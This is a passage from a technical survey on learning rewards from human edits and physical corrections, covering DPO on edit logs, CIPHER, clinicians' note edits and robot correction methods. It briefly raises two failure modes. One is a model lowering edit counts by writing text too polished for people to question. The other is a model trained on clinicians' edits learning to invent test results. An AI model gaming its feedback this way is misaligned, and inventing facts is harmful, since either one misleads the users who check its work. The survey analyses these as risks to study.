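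$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y') - g(y)\,]\big), \quad\text{where}\quad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. If the user changed nothing, the two terms cancel and the record has no effect on training.

The amount of editing can also serve as a penalty in training. The edit distance between y and y′ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A second model learns to predict this distance for any draft, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write drafts with a low predicted distance. This method treats an unedited draft as perfect, though it doesn't assume that an edited draft is good. It also ignores how much each change matters. Adding a missing "not" counts as one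 edit, while replacing a harmless greeting may count as six.

Edit distance also depends on who is editing. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) looked at replies to patients' messages and found that using one clinician's reply as another's draft would reduce edits to the content by only 24 per cent. A good reply can therefore have a high edit distance because a different clinician would have said something else.

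All three methods train a policy, but a policy trained with DPO also implies a reward. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of earning a high reward without departing too far from the old model. The best policy for that goal satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

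$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. Substituting this reward into the likelihood for the comparison reading gives the DPO formula. If training makes one reply ten times as probable and leaves another unchanged, the first reply's implied reward becomes 2.3β higher relative to the second's. Any error in what DPO learns from edits is therefore also an error in an inferred reward.

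### An error that more edits don't remove

Misra and colleagues prove how well each method does under certain assumptions about users. They define the optimal policy π* as the one with the lowest expected edit cost, plus a penalty for departing from the old model. They write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user turns draft y into y′, and assume that it satisfies a balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

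Misra and colleagues assume that if the optimal policy π* writes y′ three times as often as y, users are three times as likely to change y into y′ as to do the reverse. They also assume that a user will turn any draft into the best text, meaning the one π* is most likely to write, with probability at least γ.

With unlimited data, supervised fine-tuning learns the distribution of edited drafts, written q∘π_ref. To measure how far this is from optimal, they use the total variation distance D, which is 0 if two policies are identical and 1 if they never write the same text. Their contraction lemma says that one round of editing shrinks this distance by at least a factor of 1 − γ:

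$$D(q\circ\pi,\,\pi^*) \le (1-\gamma)\,D(\pi,\,\pi^*)$$

The proof first shows that editing does not change π*. If drafts already came from π*, the balance equation would make users change y into y′ as often as y′ into y, so the overall mix would stay the same. The proof then compares two batches of drafts, one from the model and one from π*. Users turn at least a share γ of each batch into the best text, regardless of the original draft, so the edited batches match on that share and can differ only in the rest.

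For a policy π̂ that supervised fine-tuning produces from n edits, this gives, with high probability,

$$D(\hat\pi,\,\pi^*) \le (1-\gamma)\,D(\pi_{\text{ref}},\,\pi^*) + \text{a term that shrinks like } 1/\sqrt{n}$$

Suppose γ = 0.3 and the old model is at a distance of 0.5 from the optimum. The first term is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, whether the company has a thousand edits or a million. Collecting new edits after each round of training reduces it to 0.245 after the second round and 0.014 after the tenth. Misra and colleagues prove that the average regret goes to zero if retraining continues this way, much as in coactive learning. In their proof, each round needs 1/(1 − γ)² times as many edits as the one before, or about twice as many when γ = 0.3.

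The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the error occurs. In the paper's own example, a user who satisfies both assumptions writes the best text with probability γ and otherwise picks any possible text at random. The draft doesn't influence this user's choice, so the edited drafts follow π* exactly, and supervised fine-tuning on enough of them has no lasting error.

The error can also be as large as the bound allows. Suppose that half the model's emails are too formal, and that users fix 30 per cent of these and almost never make a good one too formal. Then 35 per cent of the edited emails are still too formal, and so will be the same share of emails from a model trained on them. If that model always writes its most probable text, it will get the tone right every time, because 65 per cent of the edited emails have the right tone. But if 80 per cent of the drafts had been too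 formal, 56 per cent would still be too formal after editing, and a model trained on them that always writes its most probable text would get the tone wrong every time.

The bound for preference training has no such lasting term. In the email example, DPO ignores every email that users left alone, and nearly all the others changed from too formal to right. It can therefore learn which tone is better from the 15 per cent of emails that users fixed. More generally, a log can contain the pair y and y′ either because the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the other way round. Under the balance assumption, the probability that y′ is the edited version is

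$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

where c is the expected edit cost. This is the comparison reading with the reward set to minus the edit cost.

In exchange, the preference bound requires good coverage. DPO learns to judge pairs that appear in the log, but the new model may write texts unlike any of them. If most users only changed the greeting, a policy could predict their edits almost perfectly and still be wrong about the rest of the email. The bound therefore includes a number comparing the policy's errors on pairs it would produce itself with its errors on the logged pairs, and the amount of data required grows with that number. Training on edit cost also has no lasting term, and it doesn't need the balance assumption. However, the cost must be simple enough to learn, and the old model must have written good texts often enough for users to show how little they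 would edit them.

### Whether real users fit the assumptions

γ is the probability that a user's edit produces one exact text. A 200-word request can be worded in so many equally good ways that an edit is very unlikely to produce any particular version. When γ is close to zero, the supervised bound guarantees almost no improvement. In the mug example, a person who always corrects half the distance from 0.8 to 0.2 never reaches 0.2 in one push, so γ is zero. The bound is much too pessimistic here, because each push halves the error.

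In other ways, the assumptions are too optimistic. Together, they imply that endlessly editing the same text would converge on the optimal policy. A fixed tolerance or lasting anchoring prevents this, because either can leave errors that the person never corrects. People do leave much of a draft in place. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who edited a model's text to match their own style ended up closer to the model's style than to their own unaided writing.

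Defining the optimal policy as the one whose drafts people edit least hides part of this problem, because a policy can reproduce flaws that nobody edits and still count as optimal. A model trained to reduce edits might do so by writing what people want, or by writing text so polished that they don't think to question it.

The balance equation also holds only if users sometimes make changes for the worse. How often they change y′ back into y shows how much better y′ is. If everyone who edits an email makes it less formal, the log shows which direction is better but not how informal the email should be. The penalty for departing from the old model and the length of training then determine how far DPO moves the model in that direction.

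### Strong and weak simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested these methods on two tasks, summarizing articles and writing emails, with language models simulating the users. The articles came from four sources, each with its own list of hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. The model being trained, Llama 3.1 8B, received the article but not its source or the preferences, so it had to learn from edits which style suited which kind of article.

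A strong user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on the list. A weak user picked some of the preferences each time and ignored the others. Both kinds of user would be happy with the same text, but the weak user's edits reach it more slowly. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. They tested every model on 200 new prompts with a strong user. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the model's draft. Lower is better, and values can exceed 1. The number after ± is the spread across three runs.

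| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.9455 ± 0.01 | 0.9445 ± 0.02 | 0.5108 ± 0.03 | 0.4923 ± 0.01 |
| Supervised | 0.5377 ± 0.02 | 0.9304 ± 0.19 | 0.4159 ± 0.05 | 0.4539 ± 0.03 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.0790 ± 0.06 | 0.8267 ± 0.06 | 0.3365 ± 0.00 | 0.3368 ± 0.01 |
| Both objectives at once | 0.2092 ± 0.09 | 0.3586 ± 0.01 | 0.3438 ± 0.06 | 0.4864 ± 0.01 |
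| Choosing among trained models | 0.2768 ± 0.13 | 0.4403 ± 0.03 | 0.4202 ± 0.11 | 0.3739 ± 0.04 |

Supervised fine-tuning on strong users' summaries cut the edit cost by more than 40 per cent. Fine-tuning on weak users' summaries lowered it only from 0.9445 without training to 0.9304, a gain far smaller than the spread. The theory predicts this result when edits rarely reach the optimum. For emails, training on strong users' data also worked better than training on weak users' data, but the difference was small.

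DPO did about equally well when trained on strong and weak users' emails, which also fits the theory. But after training on strong users' summaries, it did worse than no training (1.0790 against 0.9455), which the theory doesn't predict. The models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut the repeated text before scoring. The poor result may therefore come from unstable training rather than from treating edits as comparisons. But the models trained on both objectives had the same tendency and still did well on summaries, so repetition may not fully explain the result.

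Misra and colleagues repeated the test with a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the user, without retraining anything. Supervised fine-tuning on weak users' summaries now clearly beat no training, at 0.7698 against 0.8558 (lower is better), and was level with DPO at 0.7800. DPO's apparent advantage with weak users' summaries therefore depends on which model acts as the user in testing. The finding that weak edits harm supervised fine-tuning is more robust, as training on strong users' summaries still gave a much lower 0.4890.

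The two methods at the bottom of the table combine the others. Optimizing the supervised and preference objectives together gave by far the best summaries, which Misra and colleagues attribute to the combination exploiting the different strengths of the two methods. With weak users' emails, however, the combination was hardly better than no training. The last method keeps the separately trained models, including the combined one, and chooses among them during the test. It favours the model with the lowest average edit cost so far but still tries the less-used ones. Its worst-case shortfall from the best method was the smallest, at 0.1586, but the combined objective's was close, at 0.1612. The researchers did not test training on edit cost because it was hard to implement.

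The weak users were also easier to learn from than many real people would be. They ignored different preferences each time, so every preference appeared in some of the edits. If someone always overlooks the tone of an email, their edits would never show which tone they prefer. Testing that case would require simulated users who neglect the same preference throughout.

### Describing the preference in words

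A system can also learn from edits without fine-tuning. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare each draft with its edited version and describe the preference that would explain the change, such as "bullet points". For a new document, their method, CIPHER, finds similar earlier documents, merges the descriptions stored with them and adds the result to the prompt.

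A preference inferred from an edit can apply more broadly than the edit itself. If a user turns only the first half of a summary into bullet points, a description such as "prefers bullet points" applies to the whole of the next summary. That corrects for a user who stopped editing early, but it is wrong if they wanted bullet points only in the first half. When the edit distance is below a threshold, CIPHER also treats the edit as approval and stores the preference it had just used as the right one for that document. Gao and colleagues did this because the language model would otherwise infer from the tiny edit that the user had no preferences. A user who is too busy to edit therefore confirms the preference CIPHER had already used.

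In tests with GPT-4 acting as the user, over 200 documents per task, CIPHER reduced total edit distance by about 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. Giving the model the true preferences reduced it by 86 and 94 per cent respectively, so CIPHER still missed much of the preference, especially for summaries. Inferring one preference for all documents from the early edits made summaries worse than not learning, because the user wanted different styles for different sources.

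Gao and colleagues also had three people edit summaries, some written with CIPHER and some with the true preferences. Total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for the others. The researchers told the editors which preferences to edit for, so the result is weak evidence of what people would correct unprompted.

An advantage of a written description is that the user can read it and delete what is wrong. One participant in *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of people writing emails with AI, always replaced the model's stock opening with their own greeting and wanted the system to save such changes. A list of saved edits would still miss changes the person never thought to make.

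### Edits by professional writers and clinicians

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained an explicit reward model on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, using quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. It is reasonable to treat these edits as improvements because, in the earlier study that produced them, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that writers consistently ranked paragraphs edited by other writers above both unedited paragraphs and those edited by a language model.

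A reward model trained only on which paragraph in each pair was edited matched 67.7 per cent of the judgements in a benchmark of writing quality. A model trained on the scores matched 73.4 per cent, and one trained on both matched 74.3 per cent. When the researchers applied the writers' edits to a draft one at a time, each edit raised the combined model's median score by 0.2, although the model was trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. Nine professional writers then ranked new drafts and revisions, and their rankings matched the model's preferences 66 per cent of the time.

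Chakrabarty and colleagues judged that a model trained only on the edited paragraphs had not fully learned to reward better human prose. They therefore added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, which they scored at 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, which they scored at 7.5. The edits had taught the model what improves an AI draft, but it also needed examples of excellent writing that had not started as AI drafts.

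Doctors' edits raise a different problem, which would remain even if every edit were optimal. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 patient-visit notes drafted by an AI product. They estimate that clinicians added information unsupported by the model's inputs to more than 45 per cent of the notes they edited. For example, a doctor may add a recent test result that wasn't in those inputs. The edited note is better, but a model trained to produce it from the same inputs learns to make up test results.

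The real notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits. They had a language model revise AI-written hospital summaries to match the content and style of summaries that clinicians had written. Supervised fine-tuning on the revisions made three models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. Their accuracy scores on a five-point scale fell from 2.32 to 2.14, from 3.39 to 1.94 and from 2.92 to 1.95. The simulated edits made the drafts fully match the clinicians' summaries, so the loss can't be due to editors who stopped early.

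Using a filter to undo the unsupported edits before training largely prevented the damage. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained on filtered edits, its summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases. The filter requires the model's original inputs as well as the edited text, and it makes mistakes, agreeing with clinicians on 78 per cent of the edits to one model's drafts.

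Jeong and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but preference training would probably have the same problem. The note with the new test result is better than the draft, so DPO would also make the model more likely to invent a result.

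## Ways of reading a correction without assuming it is optimal

When a person pushes the mug from 0.8 to 0.5, the demonstration reading gives a weight of exactly 0.5, although the true weight is 0.8. Readings with weaker assumptions about the person usually leave a range of possible weights. To compare them, suppose the same person moves the mug half the needed distance from three starting heights: from 0.8 to 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.3, and from 0 to 0.1. The table lists the readings roughly by the strength of their assumptions.

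| Reading | What it assumes about the person | Weight after 0.8 → 0.5 | Weight after all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | They pushed the right way | Above 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Comparison | They made the height better | Above 0.35 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Timing | They step in only for errors above 0.1 | Above 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Known shortfall | They stop with a regret of at most 0.09 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
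| Effort | They trade height against the square of the distance moved | 0.5 or more | 0.8 |
| Demonstration | They stopped at the best height | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |

### Using only the direction of a push

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, assume only that a push points in a direction that would improve the robot's motion. If J is the true cost (the reward with its sign reversed) and a is the push, the constraint is

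$$\langle -\nabla J(\xi_R),\, a\rangle > 0$$

This means the push is less than 90 degrees from the direction in which the cost falls fastest. The size of the push doesn't matter. Lowering the mug from 0.8 shows only that the best height is below 0.8, so θ is above 0.2.

Each push therefore cuts the space of possible weights in two, and the robot keeps one side. Jin and colleagues prove that the cut passes through the robot's current estimate, so they place the estimate near the middle of the remaining space. With r weights to learn (r of 2 or more), each correction removes at least 1/r of the space. In the height example, the first push leaves the weights from 0.2 to 1, and the robot tries the middle one, 0.6, which puts the mug at 0.4. A second downward push leaves 0.6 to 1, and the robot tries 0.8, which is correct. It would have needed the same number of pushes if each had covered only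 a tenth of the distance.

Ignoring the size of a push also protects against overcorrection. When the mug is at 0.25, a push improves its position only if the mug ends up between 0.15 and 0.25, but any downward push is in the right direction.

Seventeen people tested the method in two keyboard games, teaching a simulated robot arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated drone to fly through a gate. Successful rounds took an average of 11.2 corrections for the arm and 12.2 for the drone with the feature-difference update, which depends on the size of a correction. They took 3.7 and 3.3 with the directional method. Success rates rose from 80 to 98 per cent for the arm and from 82 to 94 per cent for the drone. The games may exaggerate the advantage, because people set the size of a correction by how long they held down a key, which is less natural than pushing an arm. Jin and colleagues didn't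 test a robot that fits its reward fully to each correction.

The method fails when someone pushes the wrong way. If they knock the mug upwards from 0.4, the robot discards every weight above 0.6, including the true one, and never recovers it. Jin and colleagues let the robot average several pushes before each cut, which helps with occasional slips but not with a mistake the person makes every time.

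### Comparing the corrected trajectory with the original

The comparison reading also uses where the correction ended. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, write its assumption as r(ξ_C) > r(ξ_R), and stress that the person only needs to improve the trajectory slightly. In the height example, the improvement is

$$r_\theta(h_C) - r_\theta(h_R) = (h_R - h_C)\,\big(h_R + h_C - 2(1-\theta)\big)$$

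If the person lowers the mug, this is positive whenever the best height, 1 − θ, is below the midpoint between the old and new heights. The midpoint of 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.65, so θ must be above 0.35. That is true but weak, since it allows θ to be 0.5 or 1 as well as 0.8.

Allowing for noise doesn't make the correction much more informative. With β = 50, the comparison likelihood is 98.9 per cent for a weight of 0.5 and almost 100 per cent for 0.8, so the correction barely favours the true weight. The likelihood keeps rising up to θ = 1, so a robot that picked the most likely weight would carry the mug at the bottom of the range.

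A robot can still make good use of the range by averaging over it. If all weights from 0 to 1 were equally likely before the correction, the average afterward is 0.675, and the best plan is to carry the mug at 0.325. This is closer to 0.2 than the 0.5 from the demonstration reading. It also leads to the right choice between the shelf gaps at 0.1 and 0.7, whereas the demonstration reading leads to the wrong one.

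A hundred more corrections from 0.8 to 0.5 would leave the range almost unchanged, but corrections from other heights narrow it. Moving the mug from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the lower limit to 0.65, and moving it from 0 to 0.1 sets an upper limit of 0.95. The most useful corrections start close to the ideal, on either side of it. Coactive learning gets such corrections by changing the system's behaviour as it learns, whereas preference training on a fixed log of edits is limited to the drafts in that log.

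The comparison is misleading if the person made things worse, as people often did in the Q-OIL takeovers. If someone wants the mug at 0.2 but pushes it from 0.35 to 0, it ends up slightly further from their ideal. The comparison reading then requires a weight above 0.825, which excludes the true weight.

The optimality assumption is also easy to reintroduce by accident. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score each correction above the motion it replaced. They also train it to score the correction above small random deformations of itself, assuming that the person showed the right way to do that part of the task. In the height example, ranking 0.5 above both 0.45 and 0.55 restricts θ to between 0.475 and 0.525, which is nearly the same result as reading the correction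 as an optimal demonstration.

The extra comparisons are useful because Mehta and Losey's network has no ready-made features and needs many examples. In their simulations, a robot that learned from demonstrations, corrections and rankings had lower regret than one that learned from only one or two of these. But the simulated people gave feedback meant to maximize their reward, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles half-finished corrections.

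### Working out the rest of the corrected path

Spreading a push along the path, as Bajcsy and colleagues do, is only one way to work out the rest of the corrected trajectory. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, look for the smallest change to the original path that goes through the corrected point and keeps the start and end fixed:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\xi-\xi_R\|_A^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi(t) = \text{the corrected point}$$

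The matrix A determines what counts as a small change. If it measures ordinary distance, only the corrected point moves. If it measures changes in velocity, the correction spreads along the path and fades evenly towards both ends. A third choice, a bell-shaped kernel, lets the designer set how far the correction spreads.

This choice affects the demonstration reading more than the comparison reading. Suppose the mug's path has eleven points, all at a height of 0.8, and the person pulls the middle one down to 0.5. If only that point moves, the path's average height is 0.77, and treating the path as optimal gives a weight of 0.23. If the correction spreads evenly, the average height is 0.66 and the weight is 0.34. The comparison reading requires a weight above 0.35 in the first case and above 0.30 in the second.

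Zhang and Dragan compared the options in simulated rooms, using 25 rooms for each combination of the number of object types and the number of objects per type. The simulated person always corrected the point furthest from the ideal path and put it exactly where it should have been. Spreading the correction widely worked better in simple rooms. Narrower changes worked better in cluttered rooms, because a wide deformation could move other parts of the path past objects the person hadn't been thinking about, and the robot would then change its weights for those objects too. Their user study also favoured spreading the correction, particularly in uncluttered scenes.

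This method infers which other parts of the path the person meant to change. It doesn't address whether they moved the corrected point far enough.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) avoids unintended changes to the path by keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person move the objects. In one scene, a cup stood next to a laptop that the robot had to avoid. None of the models could identify the laptop as the object that mattered from movements of the arm, but one could when the laptop itself moved. Ngui and colleagues made all the examples themselves, so how ordinary users would edit a scene is untested.

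### Using the original behaviour as a bad example

In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons tested whether a robot learns more from a correction if it also uses the behaviour being corrected. Their robot, a seven-jointed arm, learns from examples how much time to spend in each region, such as each part of a whiteboard or each angle of a cup, rather than inferring a reward. It takes a weighted average of the examples, giving good ones positive weights and bad ones negative weights.

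In Pang and colleagues' first experiment, eight people watched a robot arm put a peg in a hole, pour foam balls into a container, and draw and erase a square. The researchers had programmed the arm to make various errors. People typically intervened two to four seconds after an error began, so the motion just before a correction usually contained the mistake. This gave the researchers the idea of using that motion as a bad example.

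The second experiment had two tasks, delivering a cup without tilting it and cleaning a whiteboard. The robot always learned from five examples, in different mixtures of demonstrations and corrections, and the researchers then measured its average performance over 20 runs. They compared three ways of using a correction:

- adding only the corrected trajectory, as a good example
- also adding the robot's motion before the correction, as a bad example
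- also adding, as a further bad example, the next 1.5 seconds of the motion that the robot had planned

With five demonstrations and no corrections, the cup was more than 20 degrees from upright. One demonstration and four corrections reduced this error by over 30 per cent when the robot used only the corrected trajectories. Adding the bad examples brought the reduction to nearly 50 per cent, which Pang and colleagues report as a 20 per cent gain over using the corrected trajectories alone. On the whiteboard, the bad examples helped only slightly. Including the planned motion worked best there, and with four corrections it left about half as much of the writing uncleaned as demonstrations alone.

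The height example suggests why treating the original height as a bad example might help. If the corrected height of 0.5 has a weight of 1.5 and the original height of 0.8 has a weight of −0.5, their weighted average is 0.35. The negative weight moves the robot further in the direction of the correction, which compensates for a person who stopped early. Weights of 2 and −1 give exactly 0.2, but weights of 2.5 and −1.5 give 0.05, which is too low. A designer is in effect guessing how far short the person stopped when choosing the weights.

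In the first experiment, people spent about as long correcting movements that contained no error as correcting faulty ones, perhaps because they had come to expect mistakes. Using an error-free original as a bad example would teach the robot to avoid something it had done correctly.

### Learning from when people step in

The absence of a correction is also evidence of what a person wants. Suppose someone corrects a mug's height if and only if it is more than 0.1 from their ideal. If they push the mug down from 0.4, their ideal must be below 0.3. If they leave another mug alone at 0.25, their ideal must be between 0.15 and 0.35. Together, these observations put the ideal between 0.15 and 0.3, and so θ between 0.7 and 0.85, without using the height where the push ended. The inference fails if the person overlooked the second mug, or if their tolerance isn't 0.1.

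Spencer and co-workers used both interventions and the lack of them to constrain a robot's estimates of value. In MILE, a method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, the probability that a person intervenes rises as the value of what they would prefer exceeds the value they expect from the robot by more than some threshold.

Wang and Fitzgerald, whose 876 corrections came from 120 people supervising a pick-and-place arm, compared several ways of using timing. The researchers turned each correction into pairs of situations or paths, one better than the other, and trained a value function V to score the better one higher. The probability of a pair is

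$$P(a \succ b) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{V(a)-V(b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Θ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise.

They built pairs from the part after the intervention in two ways. One compares the average value of the whole corrected path with that of the path the robot had planned. The other divides both paths into 30 matching points and assumes the corrected path is better at every point. For the time before the intervention, they tried assuming either that each moment is worse than the one before it, or that value rises to a peak and then falls, with the program estimating where the peak was.

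The researchers tested the value functions on two tasks. In goal inference, the program had to infer from a correction where the person wanted the object to go, choosing among points one centimetre apart on a 40-by-60-centimetre area. The score is the KL divergence between its answer and a narrow distribution around the true goal. The second task, forecasting, is the earlier test of predicting how soon the person would step in. The table gives results from the model-selection stage, and lower is better in both columns.

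| Assumption behind the pairs | Goal inference (KL divergence) | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path is better overall | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Corrected path is better at every point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Value falls until the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Value rises, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The point-by-point comparison gave the best estimates of the goal but the worst forecasts, which makes sense because it contains no information about what led up to the correction. Comparing whole paths gave poor and highly variable goal estimates, which is a reason for caution about the plain comparison reading, since it makes only that one comparison per correction. But the point-by-point version relies on a stronger assumption, because a good correction could be worse than the original at some points.

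These value functions were neural networks. With a linear value function, which most work on corrections uses, the point-by-point score for goal inference worsened from 0.073 to 1.574, and the other methods also did much worse. The form of the value function therefore mattered more than the choice of pairs.

Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the point-by-point value function with the one that falls until the intervention, and compared the result with MILE-2V, their adaptation of MILE. MILE-2V has one value function for what the person prefers and another for what the person expects of the robot. It learns from the timing of interventions and treats each step of the correction as a noisily rational choice among possible next positions.

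The combination was significantly better than MILE-2V at both tasks. It had the lowest error in goal inference, though not significantly lower than either of its two parts alone. In forecasting, it came second to the falling-value function, but the difference was not significant. On people whose corrections were not used in training, MILE-2V became significantly worse at goal inference, while the combination maintained its performance on both tasks.

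These results show that a program can learn something useful from corrections without treating them as optimal. They don't show that this works better than assuming optimality, because no baseline treated whole corrected trajectories as optimal. The training also used the true goals, which a robot learning from someone's corrections at home wouldn't have. Wang and Fitzgerald never used the learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether better goal inference would lead to behaviour that people correct less.

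### Setting a limit on how far people fall short

A designer who can say how suboptimal a correction might be can use that as a constraint. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for demonstrations by several imperfect people. For each person k, they keep every reward under which that person's behaviour ξ_k loses at most ε_k compared with the best behaviour:

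$$\max_{\xi} r(\xi) - r(\xi_k) \le \varepsilon_k$$

The rewards that remain are those that satisfy the constraints for everyone. Setting every ε_k to zero gives the demonstration reading.

In the height example, the regret at 0.5 is 0.09. If the limit is also 0.09, the correction to 0.5 allows weights from 0.2 to 0.8, and all three corrections together allow 0.6 to 0.8. The true weight is at the edge of this range. If the designer sets the limit at 0.04, only a weight of 0.7 satisfies all three constraints, and the designer has no sign that it is wrong. With a limit of 0.01, no weight satisfies them all, so the designer can at least tell that the limit is too strict.

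Kim and colleagues prove that data can identify the right rewards even if nobody behaves nearly optimally, provided that different people's behaviour rules out different wrong rewards. They tested this in a grid world with 20 portals, where each simulated person knew how to use only one. They measured how suboptimal the truly best behaviour appeared under the learned reward. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

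They found a similar advantage with a small language model that learned to use five arithmetic tools from five simulated people, each of whom knew one tool. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum-entropy IRL.

The people in these tests made different mistakes, so together they covered the whole task. Corrections that all start at 0.8 and stop at 0.5 share the same mistake, so with a limit of 0.09, adding more of them does not narrow the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

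### Estimating effort from several starting points

Corrections from different starting points can show how far people tend to stop short, so that nobody has to guess. Adding noise to the earlier effort model gives the likelihood

$$P(h_C \mid h_R) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\big[-(h_C-h^*)^2 - \lambda\,(h_C-h_R)^2\big]\Big)$$

The most likely end height is still the weighted average (h* + λh_R)/(1 + λ), so it rises linearly with the starting height, with slope λ/(1 + λ).

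Two starting points are enough to find the line. When the robot's starting height drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the end height drops from 0.5 to 0.3, so the slope is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which gives λ = 1. The line's height at h_R = 0 is 0.1, and multiplying by 1 + λ gives a best height of 0.2. At 0.2 the end height equals the starting height, so the person would leave a mug there alone. The third correction, from 0 to 0.1, lies on the same line.

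The estimated best height lies outside the range covered by the first two corrections, so small errors matter. If the second correction had ended at 0.35 instead of 0.3, the estimate would be 0.32. Errors matter more when the starting points are close together. From 0.7, the person should stop at 0.45. If they stop at 0.5, the slope between this correction and the one from 0.8 is zero, and the robot estimates the best height as 0.5. If they stop at 0.4, the slope is 1 and the model has no solution.

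The model's assumption about why people stop can also be wrong. For starting heights of 0.8 and 0.5, corrections by the person with a tolerance of 0.1 give a slope of zero, so the robot infers an ideal of 0.3. Corrections by the person who can move the arm by only 0.3 give a slope of 1. Corrections from at least three heights, on both sides of the ideal, would show that neither person's behaviour follows a single straight line.

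All this follows from the effort model, and none of the experiments described here has tested it on people. The data would be easy to collect from a robot that changes its behaviour after each correction, because its starting height keeps changing. We can't estimate the slope from a log of corrections to a single version, because they all start from 0.8.

Even a perfectly measured slope doesn't distinguish effort from anchoring. Someone who stops halfway because pushing is tiring produces the same line as someone whose judgement shifts halfway towards the robot's height. Making the arm easier to push might distinguish the two, because it should reduce the slope for the first person but not the second.

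A from-scratch demonstration would show what the person does without the robot's first attempt. If they carry the mug at 0.2 themselves, this supports the estimate from the line, and a single correction from 0.8 to 0.5 is then enough to show that they correct half the distance. The demonstration alone can't distinguish saving effort from anchoring, but the researcher could show the person both heights straight after a correction and ask which is better. Someone who was saving effort would choose 0.2, while someone still anchored might choose 0.5.

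Both the line and the from-scratch demonstration would miss a preference that the robot's first attempt had formed.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

A robot can also record how unsure it is about each weight. Losey and O'Malley do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Although they begin with the comparison assumption, their filter uses a stronger one:

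$$\Phi(\xi_C) = \Phi\big(\xi_*(\theta)\big) + n$$

Here ξ_* is the optimal trajectory under the person's weights and n is noise that averages to zero, so the person aims for the best trajectory and misses at random. The resulting update resembles the feature-difference rule, but the step size depends on how uncertain the robot still is.

Repeated pushes from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore make the filter increasingly confident in a weight of 0.5, as they do under the noisily rational model. If the robot changes its behaviour after each correction, its estimate improves, but slowly. Suppose the robot's initial uncertainty about θ is as large as the noise in one correction, and the person always corrects half the remaining distance. About a third of the original error is left after ten rounds, because the filter gives each new correction less influence than the last. Losey and O'Malley's full model allows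 the person's preferences to drift, which would stop this influence from shrinking to zero.

Real errors might not average to zero, so the simulations included people who adjusted only the point of the path furthest from the ideal. The filter still learned faster than the preference perceptron, the coactive learning algorithm. Those simulations tested only one kind of bias, and the results may not apply to people who consistently stop early.

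A robot can be more careful if it tracks what it is unsure about. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person pushes the arm away from a laptop near a table. The robot can be confident that the person wants it to avoid the laptop but unsure about the table. It can then ask for a correction in a room where the table matters more, or stay away from the table until it knows. The same approach would work with weaker assumptions, since a robot using the comparison reading could continue to treat every weight from 0.35 to 1 as possible.

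### When the corrections are nearly complete

The demonstration reading is better if people nearly always finish their corrections. Suppose the person moves the mug from 0.8 all the way to 0.2. Treating the correction as optimal gives the true weight, 0.8, whereas the comparison reading shows only that the weight is above 0.5.

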